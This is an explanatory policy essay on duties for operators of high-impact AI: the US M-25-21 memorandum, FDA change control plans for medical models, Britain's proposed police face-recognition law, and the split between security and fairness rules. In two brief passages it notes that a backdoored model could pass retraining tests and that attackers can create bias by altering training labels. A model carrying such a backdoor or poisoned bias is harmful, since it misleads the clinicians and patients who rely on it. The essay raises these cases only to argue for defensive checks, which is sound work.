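The White House budget office's Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets out when US federal agencies must stop using AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this.

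An agency that does not meet these minimum practices, for example because nobody has tested the model, must safely stop using the system even if it seems to work well. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The European rule instead requires operators to stop using a system that seems dangerous, even if all its paperwork is in order.

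The memorandum covers a federal veterans' hospital but not a private hospital, a city police force or a privately owned power company. It also excludes national security systems. State frontier-AI laws, such as California's SB 53, do not fill this gap because they bind large AI developers, not the operators that use their models.

Medical-device law applies to private hospitals' suppliers. Normally, a supplier needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for each significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the supplier has been able to get a "predetermined change control plan" approved with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their risks. For example, a supplier might plan to retrain a sepsis model every three months and release the new version only if it catches at least 80% of cases in a fixed test. The supplier could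 then correct drift without waiting for a new approval. Extending the model to children would still need a new approval unless the plan included that change.

A backdoored version could pass such a plan's tests by catching 80% of cases and then be released, so the plan should also require checks on the origin of the new data. The EU Act has a similar provision for models that keep learning, which requires no new assessment for changes that the supplier specified in the original one.

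If a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death, an American hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it normally has to tell only the manufacturer. The rule does not cover a model that does not legally count as a medical device.

### Britain's plans for police face recognition

British equality law already binds police, although Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never checked whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex.

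The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, announces a law specific to this technology. It would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a legal code of practice. A new independent watchdog would monitor police forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office also intends the framework to cover other public bodies and to bring the work of several existing overseers into one organisation.

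The announcement also says that forces can start using a new algorithm in 2027 to replace the biased one in the national police search, so the old one is probably still in service.

Testing alone would not have prevented the problems with that search, because police chiefs already knew of the bias when they went back to the lower threshold. There was no rule on what must happen after a bad result. An injunction could impose one, but only if the watchdog learned of the result quickly and considered the case extreme. It would be more useful to require operators to report every failed test to the watchdog and correct the fault by a deadline.

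In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans, including the watchdog's powers to enforce compliance and Parliament's ability to add new technologies later. He had seen police forces use live face recognition in different ways, which national standards could correct. But he said the plans lacked detail on who would judge whether a technology works and is acceptable, how standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The answers depend on a Police Reform Bill that the government has yet to put before Parliament.

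### Security rules and fairness rules

Most rules and guidance deal with either attacks or discrimination. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that their voluntary advice on operational technology does not discuss fairness, bias or ethics, and refer readers to NIST's general framework on AI risk. Equality law can require a police force to check whether its software treats groups differently, but it contains little about sabotage of that software.

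This division makes sense for systems that control equipment such as pumps, where ethnic bias does not arise, and it reflects the different skills of engineers and equality lawyers. It suits a hospital or a police force badly, because an attacker can create bias on purpose, as the experiments with altered labels on chest X-rays showed. A security team that looks only at average accuracy would miss such an attack, while an equality team might notice the unequal errors and blame unrepresentative data. The hospital would then collect more data without removing the attacker's access.

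The EU AI Act covers security and bias in separate articles. Whatever the law requires, an operator can give its security and bias teams the same error rates for each group and the same log of changes. If a gap in error rates between groups appears suddenly after retraining, the two teams should investigate it together.

### The case for and against firm duties

Voluntary rules are weakest when following them is inconvenient. British police chiefs lowered their threshold again because the stricter one produced fewer leads, and the data protection regulator did not hear about the bias until more than a year later. A duty to suspend and notify would have brought an outside authority into the decision much earlier. Binding duties also help operators that are too small to negotiate. A hospital that finds a fault in a shared model has little to gain from publicising it, but a report to the supplier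 and the authorities could protect every other hospital using the model.

The main objections are cost and timing. The European Union postponed its rules because technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It warned that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly but gave no figure, so it is hard to judge whether the saving justifies the delay.

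*Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) points to a gap between the monitoring that the EU Act requires and what current methods can do. It cites NIST's finding that no validated methods or agreed measures exist for monitoring AI in service. Imposing a duty too early could entrench a poor method. For example, auditors might accept a population stability index below 0.1 as proof that nothing has drifted, although the index can stay that low even when one kind of record changes greatly. A duty to suspend use whenever there is "reason" for concern may also discourage operators from looking for faults.

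These objections are much stronger against numerical requirements for accuracy and drift than against some other duties, because suppliers that had built their systems around a bad standard would be slow to change them. Operators don't need an agreed measure of drift to keep logs, preserve evidence, name a person who can stop the model or tell the supplier about a dangerous fault, so those duties could reasonably have started on the original date.
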